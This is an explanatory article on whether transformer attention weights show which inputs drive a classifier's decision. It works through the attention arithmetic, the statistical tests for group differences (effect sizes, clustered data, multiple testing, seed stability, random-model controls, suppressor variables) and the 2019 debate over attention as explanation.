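# Do transformer attention weights reflect real discriminative features? The debate and the statistical tests

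## What attention weights are and what it means for them to explain a decision

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a sequence of pieces called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in an image, it is usually a small square of pixels. Today's chatbots and translation systems use transformers, and researchers also train transformers to classify medical scans, tissue slides and gene-expression profiles. Their defining operation, attention, recomputes the vector (the list of numbers) that represents each token as a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights in that average are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in any one token's average add up to 1.

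Because there is one weight per token, many studies use the weights to explain a model's decision, assuming that the decision was based on the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2019. Part of the debate is statistical: whether the inputs with large weights differ between the classes that the model tells apart, or the pattern of weights has another cause.

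### Computing the weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. In their design the network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys set the weights. The larger the product of one token's query with another token's key, the more weight that other token gets. The values are what the network then averages. With the queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the whole operation is

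Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key (multiply matching entries and add up). The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

This example uses invented numbers that are small enough to check by hand. The three tokens are "a dull film", d = 4, so √d = 2, and the query for "film" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

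| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0) |
| dull | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (−2, 1) |
| film | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 3) |

The output for "film" is 0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.665 × (−2, 1) + 0.245 × (0, 3), or about (−1.24, 1.40). Repeating the same steps with the queries of "a" and "dull" completes a three-by-three table of weights.

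Even this simple example shows why a weight is an awkward measure of influence. "Dull" has by far the largest weight, and it dominates the first entry of the output. But "film" contributes more to the second entry (0.73 against 0.67), because its value vector is larger there. If the value vector of "dull" were (0, 0), its weight would still be 0.665, but the word would add nothing to the output. Some analysts therefore multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. *Explainability in transformer-based models* (Karimi and Rezaeian, 2026) lists this approach separately from methods that use the weights alone.

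The weights also depend on one another. Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, describe this as competition between tokens, in which more weight for one means less for the rest. If the example had a fourth word whose key matched as well as that of "dull", the weight on "dull" would fall from 0.665 to 0.40, although neither the word nor its key would have changed.

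Without the division by √d, the same dot products would give much more concentrated weights of 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because dot products grow with d, and very large scores push softmax into a range where the network hardly learns.

### From weights to a heatmap

An attention head is one such calculation with its own three matrices. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, joined their outputs, and stacked six layers in the part of the network that processes the input. BERT, a language model that many early attention studies examined, has 144 heads (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). It therefore produces 144 tables of weights for a single sentence, and anyone who wants one picture has to combine the tables or choose one.

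Attention weights are harder to interpret when a model has many layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector that came in, so some of a token's information moves up the network by a route that the attention weights don't capture. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "film" also already contains some information from "dull", so a large weight on that position in the last layer is a weight on a mixture of tokens. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, describe a common remedy called attention rollout, which multiplies the weight tables of successive layers to estimate how much of each original token reaches the top. They also note that in image models the resulting map does not depend on the class in question. In a picture of two dogs, rollout may highlight both even when the prediction concerns only one.

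Many classifiers add a classification token, which corresponds to no word or image patch. It begins as a learned vector and collects information from the other tokens layer by layer. The model computes the class from this token at the end, so its row of attention weights is the obvious one to plot. In images the plot is easy to read because each patch has a known position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a plain transformer classifies images very well from a sequence of patches.

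Dallain and colleagues describe how to turn attention weights into a heatmap. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. They take the classification token's row from the last layer, drop the weight it gives to itself, and arrange the remaining 196 numbers back into the grid. This gives one map per head, and they merge the maps by keeping the largest value at each position. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* instead averaged the heads and enlarged the result to the size of the photograph. The choice can change the heatmap considerably. If one head out of eight gives a patch a weight of 0.40 and the others give it zero, the patch scores 0.40 by the maximum and 0.05 by the average. Readers cannot tell which rule produced a heatmap unless the paper states it.

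### Why people read the map as an explanation

The idea that attention weights can explain a transformer's decisions dates to the paper that introduced the architecture. In it, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples.

Reading attention weights as explanations is popular partly because it is convenient. The model already computes the weights to make its prediction. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that gradient-based methods require a separate procedure on the trained model. Attention maps also appear to show what the model focused on. Kadem and Zheng recall early studies of BERT that found heads linking verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake". They observe that researchers rarely stated the assumption behind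 such maps, that a heavily weighted token must matter for the decision.

Some evidence supports the assumption. Dallain and colleagues used attention maps from DINO, an image model, to choose small square regions, then revealed those regions one after another to a classifier. The classifier kept most of its full-image accuracy, so the highlighted regions contain much of what a classifier needs. But DINO learned from images without labels, and nothing in its training tied the maps to the differences between particular classes. A map can locate the bird in a photograph without showing whether the beak or the feet separate two species.

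Researchers still use attention weights to explain model decisions. Bajorath (2026) writes in *Transformer Learning in Sequence‐Based Drug Design Depends on Compound Memorization* that current methods for explaining transformers largely focus on attention weights. In a November 2026 review, Karimi and Rezaeian describe attention as widely used in language processing and bioinformatics to show which parts of the data contribute more to a prediction, but they warn that the weights may not faithfully represent the model's reasoning.

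Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*, trained LLaMA-3, an open language model from Meta, to sort surgical patients into five classes of physical health from their preoperative notes. They averaged the last layer's attention weights over all heads and ranked the phrases in each note by the weight they received from the final output token. They describe this weight as the phrase's contribution to the predicted class. For one patient in class III, the top phrases included "cirrhosis", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". Chen and colleagues write that visualizations of these weights confirm the model's focus on clinically sensible terms, but in the same discussion they call the analysis exploratory and report that some heavily weighted tokens were nonspecific or administrative.

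### Three claims in one picture

A ranking like that one invites several conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that attention weights differ between classes. A model might, on average, give some word more weight in negative film reviews than in positive ones. Group tests and effect sizes can check this, but a difference in weights implies little about the word itself. Suppose "the" is equally common in both kinds of review, but positive reviews contain more words with strongly matching keys. The weights must sum to 1, so the weight on "the" drops in positive reviews. That difference is real, but the word "the" doesn't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

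A bolder claim is that attention falls on discriminative features. A discriminative feature is a property of the input whose distribution differs between the classes. For example, "dull" appears more often in negative reviews, regardless of how any model uses the word. Checking the claim requires information from outside the attention weights, such as word counts, anatomical measurements, or artificial data in which the experimenter planted the difference.

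Most readers want to know whether the decision depends on the inputs that receive the weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the causal effect of a feature as the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on that feature, and warns against confusing this effect with the associations that most explanation methods compute. The evidence has to come from ablation, which means removing or neutralising an input or a component of the model and measuring the change in output. In a test separate from their attention maps, Chen and colleagues left the planned anaesthesia out of the input, and the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.780 to 0.734. But Innani and colleagues note that blanking out a patch of a tissue slide distorts the measured importance, because the blank patch is not tissue.

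None of these claims guarantees another. A model might always put a weight of 0.6 on the adjective, whether it is "dull" or "brilliant". Its attention would not differ between the classes, yet its decision could depend entirely on the adjective, because the value vector carries the difference. The word with the large weight and the zero value in the worked example may be a real sign of a negative review, but that head still passes on nothing from it. A model can also depend on a feature that does not separate the classes in general, such as the name of an actor who happened to appear in several bad films in the training set.

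### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful if the inputs it highlights are the ones the output depended on. In one of their examples, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents how the model reached its prediction may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

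Jacovi and Goldberg's most useful example is a made-up system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would work better with this system than without it because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation, and even improved human performance, measures plausibility and cannot establish faithfulness. A doctor's approval of "cirrhosis" and "diabetes" likewise cannot establish faithfulness.

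Innani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction for pathology. They ask whether covering a highlighted region changes the prediction and, separately, whether the region fits what pathologists know, and a model can pass either test without passing the other.

Heatmaps also rest on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. This is often untrue of language. In "not dull", the effect of each word depends on the other, and a list of single-word scores cannot express that. Jacovi and Goldberg would still rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than reject every method that fails somewhere. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample.

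### Where artifacts come from

An artifact here is a pattern in attention that comes from the architecture, the training run or how people recorded the data, rather than from the property the task is about.

Some tokens receive large attention weights whatever the input. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. In image models, the same happens to patches of empty background. One widely discussed cause is that a query's weights must sum to 1 even when no key is relevant. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that these tokens have values near zero, which makes them close to the zero-value case described above.

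Other patterns are accidents of one training run. Training involves random choices that depend on a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different trained model, possibly with different attention. *Transformer‐Based PET/CT Fusion Enables Preoperative Prediction and Prognostic Stratification*, a lung-cancer study, reports mean weights of 0.20 and 0.18 for two of eight image streams, while an even split would give each stream 0.125. The study did not measure whether those weights would stay similar after retraining, so it presents them only as description.

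Shortcuts in the data are the hardest to catch. *Does predictive accuracy reflect anatomical attention in CVM staging?* concerns models that judge skeletal maturity from neck X-rays. Their attention maps frequently highlighted rulers and bands of light at the edge of the image, in both correctly and incorrectly classified cases. If one clinic's images have rulers and that clinic also sees older patients, the presence of a ruler differs between the classes in that dataset. If attention to the ruler also differs and the decision depends on it, all three claims would hold and the heatmap would be faithful, but the model would still have learned nothing about vertebrae. Images from a clinic that takes X-rays differently could expose the problem, but more tests on the same images might not.

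## How to test whether attention differs between groups

A difference in attention between classes is the easiest of these claims to check because it requires only the attention weights and the class labels. An analyst chooses a feature, computes its share of the attention in each sample, averages the shares within each patient or other independent unit, and tests whether the two groups differ. The analyst then reports an effect size, corrects for the number of tests, and checks whether the result holds with different data or a different model.

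In a hypothetical study, a transformer classifies EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity, measured by electrodes on the scalp) by whether the patient has disorder A or disorder B. Each group has 20 patients, with 50 recordings per patient. Each of the 64 electrodes is one token. The analyst suspects that the 16 electrodes over the forehead receive more attention in one group than in the other.

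### One number per patient

In a recording, the forehead's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its 16 tokens in the classification token's row. Even attention would give 16/64, or 0.25.

Even if attention were spread evenly, a feature's share would depend on how many tokens it occupies, which can differ between samples. In tissue slides, a tumour might cover 40 of 196 patches in one patient and 20 in another, so even attention would give shares of 0.20 and 0.10. Dividing each share by the fraction of tokens that the feature occupies removes this effect. Tokens that receive high attention regardless of the input cause a similar problem. If the first token takes 0.6 of the weight in one group and 0.5 in the other, forehead shares of 0.12 and 0.15 look different, but both are 0.30 of the remaining weight. An analyst can drop such tokens and rescale the rest to sum to 1.

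The analyst should choose the feature, the layer and the rule for combining heads before comparing the groups. Someone who tries several versions and keeps the one with the largest gap has run several tests and should count them all. Using the model to choose the region to test causes another problem, discussed later with the brain scans.

Averaging each patient's 50 shares then gives 40 numbers, one per patient. The mean is 0.32 in group A and 0.26 in group B, and the standard deviation between patients is 0.08 in both.

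### The t-test and Cohen's d

The t statistic is the difference between the means divided by its standard error, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one study to the next:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m, s and n are each group's mean, standard deviation and number of patients. Here t = 0.06 / 0.0253, or about 2.4, and p is about 0.02. If the two populations had the same mean share, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 2 of every 100 such studies. This version is Welch's t-test. Dowding and Haufe (2018), in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, prefer it to the better-known Student's t-test, which assumes that both groups have the same variance. With equal group sizes and equal standard deviations, as here, the two give the same t.

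Cohen's d divides the same difference by the spread between patients instead of by the standard error:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s, with s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

In the example, d is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, so the group means are three quarters of a standard deviation apart. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, relates d to t with the formula d = t√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For a given d, t grows with the number of patients. A study with 2,000 patients per group would reach the same t of 2.4 with a d of only 0.075, so readers can learn little about the size of a difference from a p-value alone.

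Small samples make d slightly too large on average. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9), which gives 0.74 here. The correction is much smaller than the uncertainty in d, which has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 in this study.

Many papers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens describes these benchmarks as arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a d of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. A probability is easier to interpret. If one draws a patient at random from each group, the difference between their shares has a mean of m₁ − m₂. When both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, that difference is also normal, with standard deviation s√2. The chance that it is above zero is therefore

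AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed data, lists the same conversion under the name common language effect size. A d of 0.75 gives an AUROC of about 0.70, so the patient from group A has the higher share in about 70% of such pairs. Attention to the forehead would still make a poor diagnostic test: a cut-off halfway between the means would classify only about 65% of patients correctly.

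A large d can also accompany a tiny difference. If the mean shares were 0.0012 and 0.0010 and the standard deviation within each group were 0.0001, d would be 2. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far a model's computation on a prompt departs from an average prediction. On this measure, prompts containing worked examples differed from random controls with a g of 2.06 in the language model GPT-2 and 2.21 in Gemma-2. The paper cautions that these values show the groups are reliably apart, but the departure itself need not be large. An analyst should therefore report the raw shares along with d.

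### Tests for skewed data

Attention shares cannot be negative, and they may cluster near zero with a long tail of larger values. The t-test's p-value may be inaccurate for small samples that are this skewed.

The Mann-Whitney U test uses only the order of the values. It compares every patient in group A with every patient in group B, and U is the number of pairs in which the patient from A has the higher share. Software usually calculates U by ranking all 40 shares from the smallest up, adding the ranks of group A, and subtracting n₁(n₁ + 1)/2, where n₁ is the number of patients in A. The example has 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, and suppose A is higher in 280 of them. As Dowding and Haufe explain, U divided by the number of pairs is the AUROC, here 0.70, and this calculation does not require normal distributions.

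If the groups did not differ, U would average n₁n₂/2 = 200, with a standard deviation of √(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12), or about 37. A U of 280 is 2.2 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. This assumes that the two groups have the same distribution when there is no effect, so the p-value can be distorted if they have the same centre but different spreads. The Brunner-Munzel test does not assume identical distributions.

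A permutation test makes the comparison by brute force. The analyst shuffles the labels A and B among the 40 patients, recomputes the difference in means, and repeats this thousands of times. The shuffled differences show what chance alone produces in these data. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the p-value as

p = (b + 1) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of shuffles and b is the number that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. With 9,999 shuffles and b = 229, p would be 0.023. Many programs have used b/N, which can be exactly zero. That is impossible for a true permutation p-value, because the real labelling is itself one of the possible arrangements. The method can use any statistic, but it still assumes that the observations are independent. In the EEG study the analyst has to shuffle patients and keep each patient's recordings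 together.

### Repeated recordings from the same patient

Recordings from one patient resemble each other, a dependence that statisticians call clustering (Moen, Fricano-Kugler and colleagues, 2016, *Analyzing Clustered Data*). Fifty recordings from one person therefore contain less information about the group than single recordings from fifty people. An analyst who skips the averaging and treats the study as 1,000 recordings per group would overstate the amount of independent data.

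The size of the resulting error follows from the example's numbers. Suppose a patient's recordings vary around that patient's own level with a standard deviation of 0.12 (a variance of 0.0144). Averaging 50 recordings reduces this variance to 0.0144/50, about 0.0003. The patient averages have a variance of 0.08² = 0.0064, so the remaining 0.0061 must come from real differences between patients. A single recording includes both sources of variation in full, so its variance is 0.0061 + 0.0144 = 0.0205 and its standard deviation is 0.143.

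| | One average per patient | Every recording separate |
|---|---|---|
| Values per group | 20 | 1,000 |
| Difference in means | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.143 |
| Cohen's d | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| t | 2.4 | 9.4 |

Pooling makes d smaller, because single recordings are noisier than averages, but it makes t almost four times as large. The p-value drops from 0.02 to less than 10⁻¹⁸, even though the number of patients is the same.

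The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures the dependence. It is the fraction of the variance in single recordings that comes from differences between patients: 0.0061/0.0205, or about 0.30. With r recordings per patient and a total variance of σ², a patient's average has a variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/r = (σ²/r) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

If the recordings were independent, the variance would be σ²/r. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, is the ratio of the actual variance to that figure. Here it equals 1 + 49 × 0.298, or about 15.6. The standard error is therefore too small by a factor of √15.6, or 3.95, and dividing the t of 9.4 by 3.95 brings it back to about 2.4. The 1,000 recordings provide about as much information about the group mean as 64 independent ones. If the groups did not differ, the pooled test would still find a significant difference about six times in ten.

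McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, use a similar example of 120 measurements from 12 mice. Neuroscientists often analyse such data with multilevel models, which estimate the variation between and within animals together. McNabb and Murayama show that a t-test on one mean per animal gives the same result as a multilevel model when every animal has the same number of measurements. Dowding and Haufe recommend giving noisier subjects less weight, because plain averages ignore how precisely each subject's mean is known. Weighting would help little in the EEG example, since noise within patients makes up less than 5% of the variance of the averages. It could help considerably if some patients supplied 50 recordings and others only three.

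When a study measures every subject under both conditions, each subject's general level cancels out of the comparison, but the individual measurements are still not independent. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* reports that false positives increase in such designs even when the effect varies only a little between subjects.

The same problem arises when several attention maps come from one source, as with patches from one slide or sentences from one document. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave language models five different instructions about each passage, and computed confidence intervals by resampling whole sets of five because the prompts in a set share their text.

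Averaging also means that two studies of the same phenomenon can report quite different values of d because one recorded its patients for longer. In the example, d would be 0.42 with a single recording per patient and would reach only 0.77 with an unlimited number. Unlimited recording would barely raise t above 2.4, whereas doubling the number of patients would raise it to about 3.4.

### Testing many heads

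Testing each of BERT's 144 heads at a threshold of 0.05 yields about seven false positives on average (0.05 × 144) if no head differs between the groups. Reporting only the best of those heads with its uncorrected p-value would then make a chance result look like a real difference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model whose weights were random. Across 300 film-review sentences, many measures of the model's internal activity correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. According to the paper, the correction was deliberately left out, and the correlations are not expected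 to survive it.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads it requires a p of 0.00035 or less, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

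p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / T) × q

where T is the number of tests and q is the false discovery rate that the analyst will accept. All results up to that rank count as significant. With T = 144 and q = 0.05, the limits for the first four ranks are 0.00035, 0.00069, 0.00104 and 0.00139. If the four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0.003, and no later one met its limit, the procedure would keep three heads. Bonferroni would keep one. A head with the p of 0.023 from the EEG example could survive only as one of at least 67 significant heads, because the limit does not reach 0.023 before rank 67.

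Permutation tests need enough shuffles to reach these limits. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/1,001, so no head could pass the Bonferroni threshold, however strong its effect. Passing it takes at least 2,879 shuffles. Programs that report p-values of zero can instead produce false positives. Phipson and Smyth calculate that 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes would give about 30 p-values of exactly zero even if no gene differed, and those genes would still count as significant after any correction for multiple testing.

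Correcting for multiple comparisons limits false positives but does not identify important heads. If two groups of inputs differ greatly, most heads may differ between them and remain significant after correction, so a significant result would not make a head unusual.

### Kinds of consistency

A p-value accounts for only one source of chance variation, the choice of patients. Checking the others requires repeating part of the study. Researchers call a result "consistent" when it holds up under repetition, but they may mean any of several quite different kinds of repetition.

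| What changes | What agreement makes unlikely | What can still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| The patients tested, with the same trained model | A chance difference between the first two groups of patients | An accident of that one model |
| The seed, with the same data | An accident of one training run | A chance difference between the patients, or a shortcut in the data |
| The split into training and test patients | Dependence on a few training cases | A shortcut found throughout the dataset |
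| The dataset, from another clinic or device | A peculiarity of one clinic or device | A shortcut that both datasets share, or an effect of the architecture |

Attention weights can differ between training seeds even when accuracy is similar. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small language models up to 50 times each, changing only the seed, and compared their attention weights on the same prompts. Head 3 in one copy doesn't correspond to head 3 in another, so they matched each head to the most similar one in the same layer. On a scale where 1.0 means identical patterns, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 is inflated, because it comes from the best match among eight candidates. Longer prompts lowered the similarity further, while weight decay, a training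 setting, raised it.

Findings tied to a head's location generalise especially poorly. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) both examined several seeds of the Pythia language models. The second paper found that heads attending to the preceding token appeared at similar points in training, but their positions in the network varied considerably across seeds. A group difference reported in "layer 5, head 3" therefore describes one trained model. To claim more, researchers would have to match heads across seeds or test a quantity that does not depend on head numbering, such as the average over a layer.

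Testing five models trained with different random seeds on the same 40 people still gives a sample size of 40. If the patients in group A happen to be unusual, all five models may show the same misleading difference. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, also trains a different model for each part. Attention shares from different parts therefore come from different models, and the analyst should check that the group difference appears within each part.

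A new dataset can expose a shortcut that the other checks miss. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. The models reached an AUROC of 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. New seeds and new splits of the original images would not have revealed the shortcut, because they would have preserved the imbalance.

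### Different inputs produce different attention

Even if the forehead result passes all of these checks, the model's decisions may not depend on the forehead electrodes, and the model may not even have learned anything about them.

Attention weights are computed from the input, so two groups with different inputs will usually have different weights, even in an untrained model. *Are queries and keys always relevant?* (2024) studied a transformer that represents the quantum state of interacting particles. Before training, when its parameters were random, its attention maps varied with the input. After training, they were the same for every input. A group test might have found a difference in the untrained model and none in the trained one.

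In the EEG study, patients with disorder A might blink more than the other group. Blinks cause large voltages at the forehead, and large inputs can change the products of queries and keys even when the matrices that produce them are random. The forehead's share of attention could therefore differ between the groups even in an untrained model.

Repeating the analysis on models with random weights is a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does this for probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal activity. Probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Much of the information was already in the words. These experiments did not test attention weights, but the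 same comparison works for them. The analyst computes d in the trained model and in 100 random copies, then counts how many copies have a d at least as large as the trained model's.

Clark and colleagues found a related problem with importance maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a decision. Their models were convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier without attention weights. Five mapping methods all highlighted watermarks in test images, even for models that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether watermarks had been informative in training accounted for at most 3%. If most dogs and few cats in a test set had watermarks, the average importance of that area would therefore differ between the classes even for a model that could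 not have learned to associate watermarks with dogs.

Beating a random model would show that training affected attention to the forehead. Testing whether the output depends on that attention would require ablating the forehead signal or the attention head.

### Suppressor variables

The reverse error is to find no difference between groups and conclude that a feature is irrelevant. Suppressor variables are the standard counterexample. A suppressor has no statistical relation to the class, but it helps a model remove noise from another feature that is related to the class.

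Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a minimal case with two inputs. The first, x₁ = z + η, is the class signal z (either +1 or −1) plus noise η. The second, x₂ = η, is the noise alone. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right.

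For example, suppose an EEG study compares two disorders in which blinks are equally common. The forehead electrodes pick up the class signal plus blinks, and an electrode beside the eye picks up only blinks. If the blink noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the forehead signal has a d of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. The eye signal has a d of 0 and an AUROC of 0.50, but the two signals together separate the groups perfectly.

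An attention head can do this subtraction with constant weights. If it gives each electrode a weight of 0.5, and the value vector for the eye electrode carries its reading with a minus sign, the output is 0.5(z + η) − 0.5η = 0.5z. The weights are the same in every recording, so a test of attention finds no difference between the groups, even though removing the eye electrode would make the model much less accurate.

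Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should highlight a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the class. Wilming and colleagues adopt that definition and show that many popular methods violate it. For example, removing a feature and shuffling its values both give x₂ some importance when the noise in the two inputs is correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) treats this as a general defect of such methods.

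Whether it is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. The model in the example does depend on x₂, so a removal test that detects this is correct about the model. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as a fact about the disorder and look for a biological reason why the eye electrode differs between patients. Comparing x₂ itself between the groups would prevent that mistake, and it requires no model.

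### When a large d reflects a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how strongly a large difference between groups supports a claim about a model. They studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent a language model's internal activity as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers had been identifying "reasoning features" by comparing feature activity on text that works through a problem with activity on other text. A group test on attention weights follows the same logic but compares attention weights instead of feature activity.

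Ma and colleagues ranked the features by Cohen's d between 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts and kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. In the main experiments, the mean d of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. Picking the best of many thousands inflates d, but chance alone would rarely produce values much above 0.2 in samples this large, so the differences were real.

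Ma and colleagues then tested whether the features tracked reasoning or just particular words. For each feature, they found the words or word fragments that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text. If the feature tracked reasoning, a stray "wait" or "let" should have had little effect. Across 22 combinations, inserting these tokens activated 45% to 90% of the features. Those percentages include weak responses, with a d as low as 0.2, and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the features still showed a large response, with a d of at least 0.8.

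For features that passed, another language model wrote counterexamples, which included non-reasoning text that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. Ma and colleagues examined 248 features this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature.

This last result is less decisive than it looks. The definition was strict, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and also helped make the final judgement. Few features of any kind might pass such a test. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, which tests of single features would miss. The insertion experiment is harder to dismiss because it changed only a few words of the text.

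Small differences in how researchers prepare their groups can have a similar effect. When Mazaheri deliberately printed the correct answer's label in the prompts for only one of the two conditions, the measured effect grew by 26%.

An insertion test is just as easy to run on attention weights. In the EEG study, the analyst could add artificial blinks to group B's recordings. If the forehead's share of attention rose from 0.26 to about 0.32, blinks alone could produce the difference between the groups.

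## Text classifiers: can other attention weights give the same prediction?

In 2019, researchers began to test whether a text classifier's decision depends on the words with the largest attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that they could often move a model's attention to entirely different words without changing its prediction, and concluded that the weights don't explain the prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that this conclusion did not follow. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the most heavily weighted parts of a text and found that the weights were only a rough guide to which parts mattered to the prediction.

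Most of these experiments used recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, instead of transformers. Their arguments apply to transformers more readily than their numerical results do.

### Recurrent networks with one attention layer

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each word. Jain and Wallace mainly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. It produces one hidden state per word, and each state can carry information from the whole text. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and takes their weighted average, which a final layer turns into a prediction. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so there is no need to choose between heads or layers.

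With two classes, the final layer in effect computes

score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₜsₜ

where α is a word's attention weight and s is the score that the final layer would give to that word's hidden state alone. A sigmoid function converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Many different sets of weights can produce the same total, and that possibility is at the centre of the dispute.

Jain and Wallace trained models on seven two-class datasets. Two were for classifying sentiment, in single sentences from film reviews (SST) and in whole reviews (IMDb). The others were tweets about drug side effects, hockey and baseball posts, business and world news, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one labelled for diabetes and the other for acute or chronic anaemia. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they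 trained simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer.

### Comparing attention with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights are faithful, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted.

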